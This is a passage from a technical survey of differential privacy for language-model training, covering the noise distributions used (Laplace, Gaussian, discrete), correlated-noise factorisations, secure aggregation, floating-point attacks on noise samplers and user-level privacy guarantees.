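### One random scale for the whole vector

*PLRV-O* has another problem. It defines the noise by drawing a single scale b at each step and using it for every coordinate, but its theorem averages over b separately within each coordinate, as if each had its own scale. The proof covers only one coordinate, and the paper says that the extension to many "follows straightforwardly".

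For example, suppose C = 1 and b is either 1 or 10 with equal probability. If each coordinate had its own b, a spread-out gradient would be about as well hidden in every step as under Gaussian noise with σ = 1.41. But all coordinates in a step share one b, so half of the steps correspond to σ = 1 and the other half to σ = 10. The guarantee has to cover the steps with little noise, and an attacker can identify them by averaging the absolute values of the 125 million outputs, which gives b to within about 0.01%.

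This problem is fairly small in the runs for which Yang and colleagues list k. In those runs, k is between 141 and 60,000, so b varies by at most about 8% from step to step, and by less than 2% in most runs. With k this large, the noise is almost the same as ordinary Laplace noise, so the random scale can't be responsible for much of the reported benefit.

### A valid bound for Laplace noise

A correct bound for Laplace noise with ℓ2 clipping is simple to derive from results described earlier, and it does not need majorisation.

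1. Anna's clipped gradient shifts coordinate i by gᵢ. Laplace noise with scale b gives that coordinate a pure guarantee of |gᵢ|/b.
2. By Bun and Steinke's rule for pure guarantees, the coordinate has a ρ of at most gᵢ²/(2b²).
3. The noise is independent across coordinates, so the values of ρ add up to at most C²/(2b²). Gaussian noise with σ = b has exactly this value.
4. Sampling comes last. The formula for a sampled step uses the average of rᵏ, where r is how many times as likely an output is if the step uses Anna's text. Step 3 implies that this average is at most e^((k² − k)·C²/(2b²)), which is again the value for Gaussian noise with σ = b.

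A developer can therefore use a Rényi accountant written for Gaussian DP-SGD and enter b/C as the noise multiplier. The result holds for models of any size and for every gradient that ℓ2 clipping allows. For large models, the bound is nearly the best possible because a spread-out gradient comes very close to it, so the √2 penalty for Laplace noise remains.

If the noise scale b is random, the developer can assume that the attacker knows b, choose a value that b almost never falls below, run the accountant with that value, and add the small probability that b falls below it to δ.

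### What the valid bound gives for the reported runs

In the proofs, padding the gradient with the list x overstates the privacy loss, while treating the batch draws as independent understates it. A reported ε can therefore be too large or too small, depending on which effect is larger.

*PLRV-O* lists enough settings to check some of its runs. The table uses 1/(kθ) as the typical value of b and does not account for variation in b. The digit runs train a network of about 26,000 parameters for 300 steps, and the CIFAR-10 runs fine-tune an 85-million-parameter image model for 250 steps.

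| Run | C/b | Reported ε | ε from the valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.065 | 0.03 |
| handwritten digits | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| handwritten digits | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.17 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

In the first four runs the true guarantee is stronger than the reported one. In the last, where there is less noise, the reported ε is smaller than the valid bound supports. Its scale also varies the most, by about 8%, which would raise the 2.0 further. (A numerical accountant might still bring the figure down, since Rényi accounting is not exact.)

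For three of the digit runs, including two in the table, the printed θ implies a C/b between 4.8 and 7.2, close to the value in the counterexample. These three θ values are probably misprints. If they are divided by ten, the paper's formula reproduces the reported ε of all six digit runs to within about 5%. As printed, they would give an ε many times larger than reported. For the CIFAR-10 run listed at 0.46, the formula gives about 0.8.

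Mohammady and colleagues do not list b for their language-model runs, so readers cannot recompute ε for those runs from the paper alone. At strict privacy levels, C/b tends to be small, so the reported values may well be conservative. They still need a valid proof, because a developer who relied on the theorem when adding little noise could promise far more privacy than the model has.

### The accuracy gains remain unexplained

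Even with a valid accountant, it would be unclear why the new noises did so much better than the Gaussian in some tests, since the published settings indicate that they add more noise than the Gaussian does.

In the CIFAR-10 run at ε = 0.46, the *PLRV-O* noise on each coordinate has an average absolute size of 9.17, which is 1.83 times the clipping threshold C of 5. The Gaussian baseline, with a noise multiplier of 1.88, averages 1.50·C. The gap in standard deviation is wider, at 2.6·C against 1.9·C. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that *PLRV-O* outperforms the Gaussian baseline by about 10 percentage points on this task.

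The same puzzle applies to Lap2. When the noise is large, the padding in its formula requires a Laplace scale b of about 2.4σ for RoBERTa-base, which makes the standard deviation about 3.4 times that of the Gaussian noise at the same reported ε. Training that stays accurate with this much noise would do at least as well with the smaller Gaussian noise.

Differences in clipping, tuning or software are more likely causes than the shape of the noise. The pseudocode in both papers leaves some doubt about what the software does, because it divides the gradients by the batch size before adding the noise. With a typical batch size, this would add hundreds of times more noise than the analysis assumes, so the actual code probably does something else.

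The two papers' scores also show how much the other settings matter. Both sets of experiments trained DistilGPT-2, a small language model, on the same task, turning tables into sentences. The BLEU scores at ε = 1 were as follows.

| Paper | Batch size | Gaussian | New noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap2 | 80 | 22.8 | 27.3 |
| *PLRV-O* | 1,024 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

Plain Gaussian noise in one paper scored almost twice as high as the proposed replacement in the other. The two Gaussian baselines differ by 28 points, more than twice the larger gain from changing the noise.

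The baseline of 50.25% for RoBERTa-large at ε ≈ 0.2 raises a similar question. In Mohammady and colleagues' experiments, the smaller RoBERTa-base still reached 87.16% with Gaussian noise at ε = 0.54. Stricter privacy requires more noise, so performance could collapse between the two values of ε. But a baseline that has learned nothing is weak evidence of how well Gaussian noise could do with a larger batch or a different learning rate.

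Yang and colleagues also tested their privacy guarantee with an attack. They planted one unusual example in the training data, trained models with and without it, and measured how well an attacker could tell the two groups apart. The attack's lower bound on ε never exceeded the theoretical value. This is weak evidence for the proof, because the true ε can be higher than the lower bound. For the language tasks, they also had only 20 models per test, so at 99% confidence even an attack that made no mistakes could not give a lower bound above about 1.4.

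### Unequal coordinates

Laplace noise can beat Gaussian noise in many dimensions if the coordinates have very different sensitivities and the designer knows them in advance. Mohammady and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Muthukrishnan and Kalyani on this idea, which they call coordinate-wise disparity.

A small calculation shows why it can work. Suppose one person can change the first number by at most 1, the second by at most 1/2, the third by at most 1/4, and so on indefinitely, and each number can have its own noise level. The total variance is smallest when the Laplace scale b is proportional to the cube root of each limit, or the Gaussian standard deviation σ to the square root of each limit. At ε = 1, the total variance is then 39.5 for Laplace noise, with a pure guarantee, and 55.7 for Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵.

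The result depends on the limits on each coordinate's change falling quickly from one coordinate to the next. In this example, almost all of the possible change is in the first few coordinates, so the infinite-dimensional problem behaves like one with only a few dimensions. Gradients have no such limits, so the designer would have to impose them by clipping each coordinate separately, which would remove most of the signal from any example whose gradient is spread out. The method might still suit a model in which public data reliably shows that a few parameters matter far more than the rest.

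The earlier flipped Huber mechanism (Muthukrishnan and Kalyani, 2023) combines a Laplace-like centre with Gaussian tails. According to Liu and colleagues, it is close to optimal in several dimensions, but in one dimension it does not improve on the Laplace distribution with cut-off tails.

### Random lengths and directions

In a 2026 paper for the SIGMOD database conference, Shuainan Liu and colleagues analyse the privacy loss of noise by separating the noise's magnitude from its direction, according to Mohammady and colleagues.

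If noise has no preferred direction, the designer can choose only the distribution of the noise vector's length. With millions of coordinates, an attacker can estimate that length from the output, as with the α-stable noise described earlier. A more careful analysis can tighten the guarantee stated for such noise, but in a large model a random length has no advantage over a fixed one.

### Logistic noise for sign-based training

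In 2024, Jang, Hwang and Yang proposed logistic noise for training that uses only the sign of each noisy coordinate. The logistic distribution looks like a Gaussian with somewhat heavier tails. If the true sum on a coordinate is G and the noise has scale s, the noisy sum is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−G/s)), which makes the method easy to analyse.

When the noises hide a spread-out gradient equally well, sign-based training keeps about 8.5% more of the signal with logistic noise than with Gaussian noise, and 25% more with Laplace noise. Logistic noise is therefore a reasonable choice for sign-based training, but Laplace noise should do better when privacy noise dominates. If the optimiser uses the noisy values themselves, logistic noise needs a standard deviation about 5% larger than Gaussian noise does.

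## Noise that is summed across devices or correlated across steps

In the training methods described so far, one trusted party draws all the noise and adds a fresh draw at every step. Systems that learn from text on people's phones can instead have thousands of phones each add a small share of the noise, so that no server holds the unprotected sum. They can also make the noise in one step cancel part of the noise from earlier steps, which leaves less noise in the finished model. Both methods depend on how noise behaves when draws are combined.

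### Sums and rotations

The sum of independent Gaussian draws is again Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Laplace noise lacks this property. The sum of two independent Laplace draws of scale b has the density

(1/(4b)) · (1 + |z|/b) · exp(−|z|/b).

This density has a rounded top instead of a sharp peak, so it is not a Laplace density of any scale. With more draws, the sum gets closer and closer to a Gaussian. The variance times the Fisher information is 2 for one Laplace draw but already 1.19 for the sum of two, and the Gaussian minimum is 1. (The α-stable noises described earlier also keep their shape in a sum, but the Gaussian is the only one with finite variance.)

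Gaussian noise with equal variance in every coordinate also has the same distribution after a rotation, because its density depends only on the length of the noise vector. The density of Laplace noise depends on direction too. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) are equally far from the centre, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.41, so with b = 1 the density is 34% lower at the second point. Rotating two independent Laplace draws by 45 degrees produces coordinates that are neither Laplace nor independent.

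### Cancelling earlier noise

With a constant learning rate, the parameters after any step equal the starting parameters minus the learning rate times the running total of the noisy gradients. In *Improved Differential Privacy for SGD via Optimal Private Linear Operators on Adaptive Streams* (2022), Denisov, McMahan and colleagues therefore focus on the error in these totals instead of in single gradients. Independent noise adds the same variance to the total at every step. The variance grows more slowly if each step subtracts part of the noise that earlier steps added.

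Suppose a run has three steps, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are independent noise draws. Step 1 adds w₁, step 2 adds w₂ − ½w₁, and step 3 adds w₃ − ½w₂. If the draws are 0.8, −0.4 and 1.2, the three steps add 0.8, −0.8 and 1.4. The noise in the running total is then 0.8, 0 and 1.4. If each step added only its own draw, it would be 0.8, 0.4 and 1.6.

The draws have to be somewhat larger than if the noise were independent at each step, because an attacker can undo the cancellation. Suppose Anna's text enters only step 1, with clipped gradient g, and the attacker has subtracted everybody else's gradients. The three outputs are then g + w₁, w₂ − ½w₁ and w₃ − ½w₂. Adding half of the first output to the second gives ½g + w₂, and adding half of that to the third gives ¼g + w₃. The attacker now has g, ½g and ¼g, each with independent noise. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss depends only on the combined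 ℓ2 norm of these three signals, which is √(1 + 1/4 + 1/16) = 1.15 times the length of g, so the standard deviation of every draw must be 15% larger.

The table compares three choices at equal privacy. Variances are relative to one independent draw.

| Share of previous draw cancelled | St. dev. of each draw | Variance of running total after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
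| half | 1.15 | 1.31, 1.64, 1.97 | 4.92 |
| all | 1.73 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |

Cancelling half of the previous draw lowers the final variance by about a third but makes the first step noisier. Cancelling the whole draw is worse than cancelling none of it.

Longer patterns of cancellation are easier to write as matrices. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) uses the term "workload" for the matrix A that turns gradients into running totals, and factors it as A = BC. Step i adds row i of C⁻¹Z to its gradient, where the rows of Z are independent noise vectors. When each person's text enters only one step, the noise required in Z is proportional to the largest ℓ2 norm of a column of C. In the example, that column is (1, ½, ¼). The error in the running totals is BZ, so a good factorisation keeps both B and the columns of C small. A different workload can describe a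 changing learning rate, as in *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025), or momentum, as in Denisov and colleagues' paper.

The gain grows with the length of the run. One well-studied choice sets B and C each equal to the square root of A. With this choice, the average variance of the running totals over 2,048 steps is about 11, compared with 1,025 for independent noise, according to a formula quoted in *Count on Your Elders*. This comparison assumes that each person's text is used in only one step and that random batches provide no extra privacy.

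### Why Laplace noise gains less

In the three-step example, a pure guarantee with Laplace noise depends on the ℓ1 norm of the column, which is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75. Cancelling half of the previous draw then raises the error, measured as the sum of the variances, from 6 to 11.5. The square-root factorisation has the same problem on long runs, because its columns contain many small entries.

Laplace noise works better with a tree. The simplest version stores noisy sums over blocks of steps, with block lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds a few of these sums to get each running total. Each person affects only one block of each size, which keeps the ℓ1 sensitivity low. *Count on Your Elders* improves the tree by giving each block up to 19 parts and by subtracting blocks as well as adding them. For example, the sum of steps 1 to 8 is the sum of steps 1 to 9 minus step 9. The paper proves that,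 for T steps and a δ of order T^−0.92 or smaller, this tree has a lower error bound than the best Gaussian factorisation.

That comparison uses a loose formula for the Gaussian, and the paper says a tighter analysis should be possible. For 10,000 steps at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the leading term of the Laplace error gives a variance of 290. The loose formula gives about 700 for the Gaussian, but exact calibration gives about 207. By this estimate, Laplace noise has the lower variance only when δ is below about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The result is for one number per step, so it could apply to a method like DP-ZO. For a full gradient, a pure guarantee would again require noise scaled to the ℓ1 norm across millions of coordinates.

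### Gradients that depend on earlier noise

When noise is correlated across steps, a privacy proof that assumes the gradients are fixed in advance may not cover real training. Each gradient depends on the current parameters, which contain noise from earlier steps, and that earlier noise also affects the noise added later. Independent noise avoids this problem because each step's noise is drawn separately.

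Denisov and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise has no such problem. If a factorisation with Gaussian noise is private for gradients fixed in advance, it has the same guarantee when each gradient depends on all earlier outputs. The only condition is that no total uses future gradients. The proof relies on rotation:

1. Any B can be written as LQ, where L uses only current and earlier rows and Q is a rotation (or a reflection).
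2. The output B(CG + Z), where G contains the gradients, therefore equals L(QCG + QZ).
3. Rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so QZ can be replaced by fresh independent noise Z.
4. Each row of QCG uses only gradients up to that step, so the mechanism is an ordinary sequence of Gaussian releases followed by a calculation that needs no data.

The same paper shows that the result fails for some other noises when δ is positive. In its counterexample, the first noise vector is Gaussian, and the second has almost no variance in the direction of the first. In high dimensions, a gradient fixed in advance is nearly perpendicular to the first noise vector, so the second still hides it. But a gradient chosen after the first step can point exactly along the first vector, where the second adds almost no noise.

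Pure guarantees still hold when gradients are chosen adaptively, for any noise, including Laplace. They limit the probability ratio for every possible sequence of outputs, so adaptive choices cannot produce a sequence whose ratio exceeds this limit.

The theorem doesn't cover Laplace noise with a positive δ, because rotating Laplace noise changes its distribution. However, the rotation is unnecessary if C uses only current and earlier gradients, as in the three-step example. Undoing the cancellation then gives a sequence of outputs that each have fresh noise, so the ordinary step-by-step analysis applies to Laplace noise too. Most current methods use matrices of this kind, so adaptivity does not rule out Laplace noise in them. The reason to prefer Gaussian noise in those methods is the same as when noise is uncorrelated.

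### Results on language models

DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), the early method of this kind, arranged Gaussian noise in a tree. Denisov and colleagues replaced the tree with optimised factorisations and trained a model with about four million parameters to predict the next word in Stack Overflow posts. Training ran for 2,048 rounds with 100 users each, and no user took part twice. With 167 users per round and a suitable learning-rate schedule, their method closed more than two thirds of the accuracy gap between the tree method and non-private training.

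The guarantee covered all of a user's posts but was weak, at ε = 18.9. Denisov and colleagues estimate that with ten times as many users, both in total and per round, training could reach ε = 1.36 at δ = 10⁻⁷ with similar accuracy.

Most training makes several passes through the data, and Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues extended the theory to multiple passes in *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning*. Combining correlated noise with random batches took longer, because privacy accounting for sampled steps relied on the noise being independent. Banded matrices made the combination feasible. If C has b bands, the attacker gets no extra views of a gradient after b steps, so the views from two uses of Anna's text don't overlap if those uses are at least b steps apart.

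Requiring a gap between uses of the same text limits how random the batches can be. An early scheme split the data into b groups and drew each batch from only one of them. Dong and Ganesh (2026) point out in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* that this makes the sampling rate b times higher for the same batch size, which weakens the privacy protection that sampling provides. Their scheme samples from all the data but skips any text used in the previous b − 1 steps.

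In *Better Batches, Better Privacy*, McKenna and Ganesh (2026) fix how many times each example is used and choose the steps at random, keeping the required gaps between them. At equal privacy, this lowers the error in the running totals by 13% to 46% compared with the grouped scheme. Without random batches, the error at ε = 1 was 75% larger than with the grouped scheme, but at ε = 8 it was the same.

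McKenna and Ganesh then fine-tuned a Gemma 4 model with two billion parameters on 80,000 PubMed texts. They trained with LoRA for 512 steps, using each text eight times, with ε between 1 and 16. For a fixed noise pattern, their scheme matched the grouped scheme's training loss at an ε 9% to 39% smaller. When they optimised the pattern for each scheme, the training loss followed the error in the running totals almost exactly (R² = 0.995). This result depended on a modified AdamW optimiser, and the error predicts the loss less well with standard Adam.

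Correlated noise can also take a lot of memory. According to *Beyond Square Roots* (2026), a method with b bands has to store b − 1 earlier noise vectors, each with one number per trained parameter. With 128 bands and two billion trained parameters, that comes to about a terabyte at four bytes per number. LoRA avoids most of this memory use because it trains few parameters. *DP-λCGD* (2026) avoids storing noise vectors by correlating each step's noise only with the previous step's, as in the three-step example, and regenerating the earlier draw from its random seed. It improves on DP-SGD and is competitive with methods that use many more bands.

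The best pattern also depends on the optimiser. In *MOMENT-DP*, Gupta and Viswanadha (2026) tested nine patterns on a private logistic regression. One pattern, designed for training without momentum, ranked second when there was no momentum. With momentum of 0.9, it ranked last under all three learning-rate schedules they tried. On a small image network, the patterns differed by less than half a percentage point, so it is unclear how much the choice matters for neural networks. All these comparisons use Gaussian noise and change only how it is correlated.

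### Sharing the noise among phones

In federated learning, phones compute updates from their own text and send only the updates to a server. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of these updates but not the individual ones.

For example, three phones hold the numbers 7, 12 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which the lower-numbered phone adds and the other subtracts. The secret numbers are 61 for the first and second phones, 33 for the first and third, and 48 for the second and third. The first phone sends 7 + 61 + 33 = 101, which becomes 1. The second sends 12 − 61 + 48 = −1, which becomes 99, and the third sends 5 − 33 − 48 = −76, which becomes 24. The server adds 1, 99 and 24 to get 124, which becomes 24, the correct sum. Each message on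 its own looks like a random number from 0 to 99.

The method needs whole numbers because a random mask hides a value perfectly only if every result is equally likely. That is possible for the whole numbers from 0 to 99 but not for all real numbers. Rounding errors would also prevent real-valued masks from cancelling exactly.

Secure aggregation alone is not differentially private, since the sum itself can reveal something about an individual user. If users don't trust the server to add noise, their phones have to add it. With n phones, each can add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ²/n, which gives the sum the same noise that a trusted server would have added. If each phone's noise had to hide that phone's update by itself, it would need the full variance σ², and the noise in the sum would have variance nσ².

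Laplace noise with scale b can also be split across n phones. Each phone adds the difference of two draws from a gamma distribution with shape 1/n and scale b, rather than a smaller Laplace draw, and the total is Laplace if every phone reports. If some phones lose their connection, the total has a sharper peak. Once a quarter of the phones are missing, the total's Fisher information is infinite, so the noise hides a gradient spread over many coordinates very poorly. With Gaussian noise, losing a quarter of the phones only lowers the standard deviation by 13%, and the phones can add a little extra noise in advance to make up for it.

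### Three kinds of whole-number noise

To use secure aggregation, each phone clips its update, scales it and rounds it to whole numbers. It then adds whole-number noise. Researchers have mainly studied three distributions for this noise.

The discrete Gaussian gives each whole number k a probability proportional to exp(−k²/(2σ²)). For whole-number data, it has the same concentrated-privacy bound as the ordinary Gaussian. A sum of discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, because even and odd totals have slightly different weights. For two draws, the relative deviation is 2·exp(−π²σ²), which is 17% at σ = 0.5, 0.01% at σ = 1, and negligible at σ = 3. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke analysed such sums in 2021 and nearly matched the accuracy of a trusted server with less than 16 bits per number.

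Skellam noise is the difference of two draws from the same Poisson distribution. Sums of Skellam draws are exactly Skellam, and standard software can generate Poisson samples. Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu proposed Skellam noise for federated learning in 2021. Their Rényi bound equals the Gaussian bound plus a small correction, which is below 0.1% when the total noise has a standard deviation of 100 rounding steps.

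Binomial noise is the number of heads in a series of coin flips, minus the expected number. Its sum across devices is also binomial, and it was an early proposal for private federated learning. Because the noise is bounded, the privacy loss can be infinite, as with the Laplace distribution with cut-off tails. An infinite loss is extremely unlikely with many coin flips, but the possibility makes the Rényi divergence infinite, so a Rényi accountant cannot be used. The original analysis gave only an (ε, δ) pair for each step, and combining these pairs over a long run gives a loose bound on the total privacy loss.

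| Noise | Sum over phones | Privacy at equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| discrete Gaussian | almost exactly the same family | same bound as the Gaussian |
| Skellam | exactly the same family | nearly the same bound |
| binomial | exactly the same family | similar for many flips, but harder to account for |

The amount of data each phone sends depends mainly on the variance, so it is about the same for all three at equal variance. The range of allowed numbers has to be wide enough that the sum rarely wraps around. If the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 100 rounding steps, a range of six standard deviations on each side takes 11 bits per parameter. Halving the rounding step adds one bit. Before rounding, phones usually apply a shared random rotation, which spreads each update over all coordinates so that no single entry is very large. Laplace noise does worse on spread-out updates,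 so the rotation further favours Gaussian-like noise.

Keyboard models are the main large-scale use of these methods. Xu and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google had trained and released more than twenty language models for its Gboard keyboard with DP-FTRL. DP-FTRL does not require the server to sample users at random, which the server cannot properly do because a phone usually takes part only when it is idle and charging. The models had concentrated-privacy guarantees with ρ between 0.2 and 2, which Bun and Steinke's formula converts to ε between 4.5 and 15.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Google also used secure aggregation in training two of the models.

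In DP-FTRL the server adds the noise, so users have to trust it to do so even if secure aggregation hides their individual updates. The phones would have difficulty adding correlated noise themselves, because cancelling earlier noise requires the earlier draws, and the phones that made them have usually left by the next round.

### When a computer rounds the noise

Privacy proofs for continuous noise assume that a computer can draw any real number. Computers actually use floating-point numbers, which are closer together near zero. In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring values are about 10⁻¹⁸ apart near 0.01 and 10⁻¹⁴ apart near 100.

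In 2012 Mironov showed that floating-point arithmetic breaks the privacy guarantee of common implementations of Laplace noise. A program typically draws a random number from a finite list and converts it with a logarithm, so it can never produce some noise values. The noisy answers it can produce therefore depend on the true answer. Suppose a clinic's true count is 100 without Anna and 101 with her. If an attacker sees a noisy count that the program could reach from 100 but not from 101, the attacker knows that Anna is not in the data. The privacy loss is then infinite, even though exact Laplace noise would give pure differential privacy.

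Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) demonstrated similar attacks on Gaussian noise in *Are We There Yet?*. Many programs generate Gaussian draws in pairs, and knowing one draw helps an attacker test whether a proposed value for the other is possible. DP-SGD exposes many consecutive draws because every parameter gets its own. They found that the generators in NumPy, PyTorch and Go were vulnerable. Their attack on DP-SGD in Opacus, a PyTorch library for private training, had a success rate of up to 92.56% at detecting whether a batch contained a particular record. The attacker must see the noisy gradients, which are visible to a federated server but not to a user of the finished model.

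Whole-number noise avoids the gaps if the program draws it with exact arithmetic. But Jin and colleagues found that two such implementations, one of them in Google's differential privacy library, leak information about the noise through timing. The programs in effect toss a coin until it lands heads, so larger noise takes longer to draw. An attacker who measured the time could estimate the noise and subtract it, with up to 99.65% success against a sum protected by discrete Laplace noise. Defences include making every draw take the same time and drawing the noise before a query arrives.

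Libraries now use several defences. Mironov's proposal rounds the noisy result to a coarser grid and limits its range, which slightly reduces accuracy. Google's library also rounds to a grid and draws its noise in multiples of the grid step. OpenDP draws discrete noise with exact arithmetic. Opacus has an optional secure mode that adds four independent Gaussian draws and divides the sum by two, which makes it much harder to work out which values were possible. The result is still Gaussian with the original standard deviation, so the privacy accounting doesn't change. This method would not work for Laplace noise, because the sum of four Laplace draws is not Laplace.

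## What the guarantee means for a person, and how much the noise family matters

The noise levels calculated so far protect one privacy unit, which in most language-model training is a single text. Most people write more than one. If Anna wrote k of the training texts, her protection depends on how the guarantee for one text extends to k texts.

### A person with k texts

Under pure privacy, removing one of Anna's texts changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Removing all k of them therefore changes it by at most a factor of e^(kε), which gives her a guarantee of kε regardless of which noise family is used.

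With a positive δ, each removal also adds an allowance of δ, and the removals that follow multiply it. The total is a guarantee of kε with an allowance of

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes this generic bound as the simplest option, but the bound weakens quickly as the number of texts grows. If ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for one text, δ rises to 0.13 for ten texts. For 13 texts, δ exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

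Gaussian noise allows a tighter calculation. In the worst case, Anna's k clipped gradients point the same way and shift the sum by k·C instead of C. That has the same effect as dividing σ by k, so μ becomes kμ. With random batches, her texts rarely fall in the same batch, but μ still grows about k-fold because she appears in k times as many batches and μ is proportional to the sampling rate.

| Texts by one person | Pure guarantee, ε | Gaussian, ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Generic bound, (ε, δ) |
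|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0.00001) |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | (2, 0.00004) |
| 5 | 5 | 6.2 | (5, 0.0009) |
| 10 | 10 | 14.4 | (10, 0.13) |

With Gaussian noise, ε grows somewhat faster than the number of texts k, but the generic bound greatly overstates the privacy loss. For ten texts at ε = 10, the exact Gaussian curve gives a δ of 0.004, while the generic bound gives 0.13.

Over a long run, a pure guarantee needs far more noise, as the clinic's repeated counts showed, even though its column looks best. In such a run, the Gaussian column also roughly describes Laplace noise with a positive δ, so having many texts weakens Anna's guarantee about equally under either noise.

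### Emails, sequences and people

The number of texts per person varies greatly. Chua and colleagues counted an average of 13.2 emails per sender and a median of 2 in their training set of 240,173 Enron emails, but one sender had 5,049. A guarantee for single emails therefore gives the most prolific sender almost no protection, though it gives the median sender some.

They tested two ways of protecting each sender equally, both with Gaussian noise. One keeps at most k emails per sender and adds enough noise to hide any k emails together. The other, user-wise DP-SGD, randomly selects people for each batch, averages the gradients of several of each person's texts, and clips that average, so each person counts as one example however much they wrote.

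Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. At ε = 1, capping the number of emails per sender and user-wise training performed about equally, with perplexities of 34.3 and 34.0. At ε = 8, capping did better, with 28.5 against 29.9. Training without privacy on ten emails per sender gave 19.5. Keeping more emails per sender supplies more varied text but requires more noise, so the best cap was five at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8.

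According to *VaultGemma*, the model's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Short documents share a sequence and long ones fill several. The training mixture can also contain the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a person whose text is in seven sequences, the generic bound gives ε = 14 and δ = 0.00002. For 13 sequences, it gives no guarantee, although a calculation specific to DP-SGD would give a tighter bound.

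For a single sequence, the protection is stronger than ε = 2 suggests. Training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. If the 13 trillion training tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence appears in about four batches, and the formula for small sampling rates gives μ ≈ 0.05. An attacker who saw every noisy gradient would then have an advantage of only about 2 percentage points over guessing. The published ε is much larger because δ is so small that ε has to cover even the very rare case in which the noise in one batch points strongly along the sequence's gradient.

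The same calculation gives a weaker guarantee for a prolific writer. Someone with 50 sequences, or roughly 40,000 words, would have a μ of about 2.3 if all the gradients pointed the same way, and the attacker's advantage could then reach about 76 points. Real texts by one person are more varied than that, but the guarantee holds even if they are not.

The guarantee for Google's keyboard models, described earlier, covers everything that one phone contributes. The unit of protection also matters in newer applied work. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, published in January 2026, fine-tunes a code-completion model on private code and mentions tailoring suggestions to one user or project as a possible use. If one developer wrote most of a project, a guarantee that covers only individual code samples would give that developer little protection.

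### When only the final model is public

The accountants described earlier calculate the guarantee for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, but somebody who downloads the finished model sees only its final parameters. The noise from later steps could therefore help hide Anna's text.

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved that it does for convex, smooth losses and a small enough learning rate. Imagine two training runs that differ only in the step that uses Anna's text, which moves their parameters apart by a distance s. Under these conditions, later gradient steps never increase that distance. If m draws of noise follow, each draw has to hide only a shift of s/m. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the parameters, hiding that shift costs α(s/m)²/(2σ²) in Rényi divergence, and m such costs add up to

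α · s²/(2mσ²).

The privacy loss therefore falls in proportion to the number of draws that follow. The person whose text comes last gains nothing.

The theorem also covers other noise. With Laplace noise of scale b, the valid bound for ℓ2 clipping gives the same formula with b in place of σ, so the √2 penalty remains. This argument does not improve a pure guarantee. For one parameter, hiding a shift of s/m gives a privacy loss of s/(m·b), and m of these losses add up to s/b, the same as hiding the whole shift s in one step. If later steps leave the distance unchanged, no other proof could improve the guarantee, because the tails of a sum of Laplace draws fall off at the same exponential rate as those of a single draw.

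*Privacy Amplification via Iteration for Shuffled and Online PNSGD* (Sordello, Bu and Dong, 2021) builds on explicit formulas for Gaussian and Laplace noise. In both, δ shrinks by a constant factor with every later step. The Gaussian formula covers any number of parameters in a bounded region, while the Laplace formula covers only a single parameter in an interval. Both require smooth, strongly convex losses, so neither applies to neural networks.

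Training usually passes over the data several times, so it uses Anna's text repeatedly. Altschuler and Talwar proved in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) that, for smooth convex losses on a bounded region, the total privacy loss still stops growing after a certain number of steps. Asoodeh and Diaz extended such results to non-convex losses in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023), and Chien and Li also weakened the smoothness condition in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024).

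The non-convex results are hard to use for a language model. Without convexity, a gradient step can push the two runs apart by a factor of up to 1 + ηL, where η is the learning rate and L limits how fast the gradient changes. Later noise then hides less of the original difference. If ηL = 0.01, all the later noise in Chien and Li's bound gives at most as much protection as the noise from about 50 ordinary steps, however long training continues. Their method also projects the parameters back into a bounded region after each step, which ordinary DP-SGD does not do. Their proof is for Gaussian noise, and they do not claim that neural networks meet its conditions in general.

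Any guarantee that the final model leaks less than all the steps together has to assume something about the loss. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks just as much. The parameters store a running total of the evidence about Anna, which the gradient updates at each step. An attack on the final model matched the theoretical limit exactly. Such a gradient has to change sharply when the parameters change slightly, and Chien and Li's conditions restrict how sharply it can change. No one trains a language model on this loss, but a guarantee for all losses would have to cover it.

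Results for other methods are similarly limited:

- *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) proves the first bound of this kind for zeroth-order training that stops growing. In the long run, ε falls in proportion to the number of random directions tried per step.
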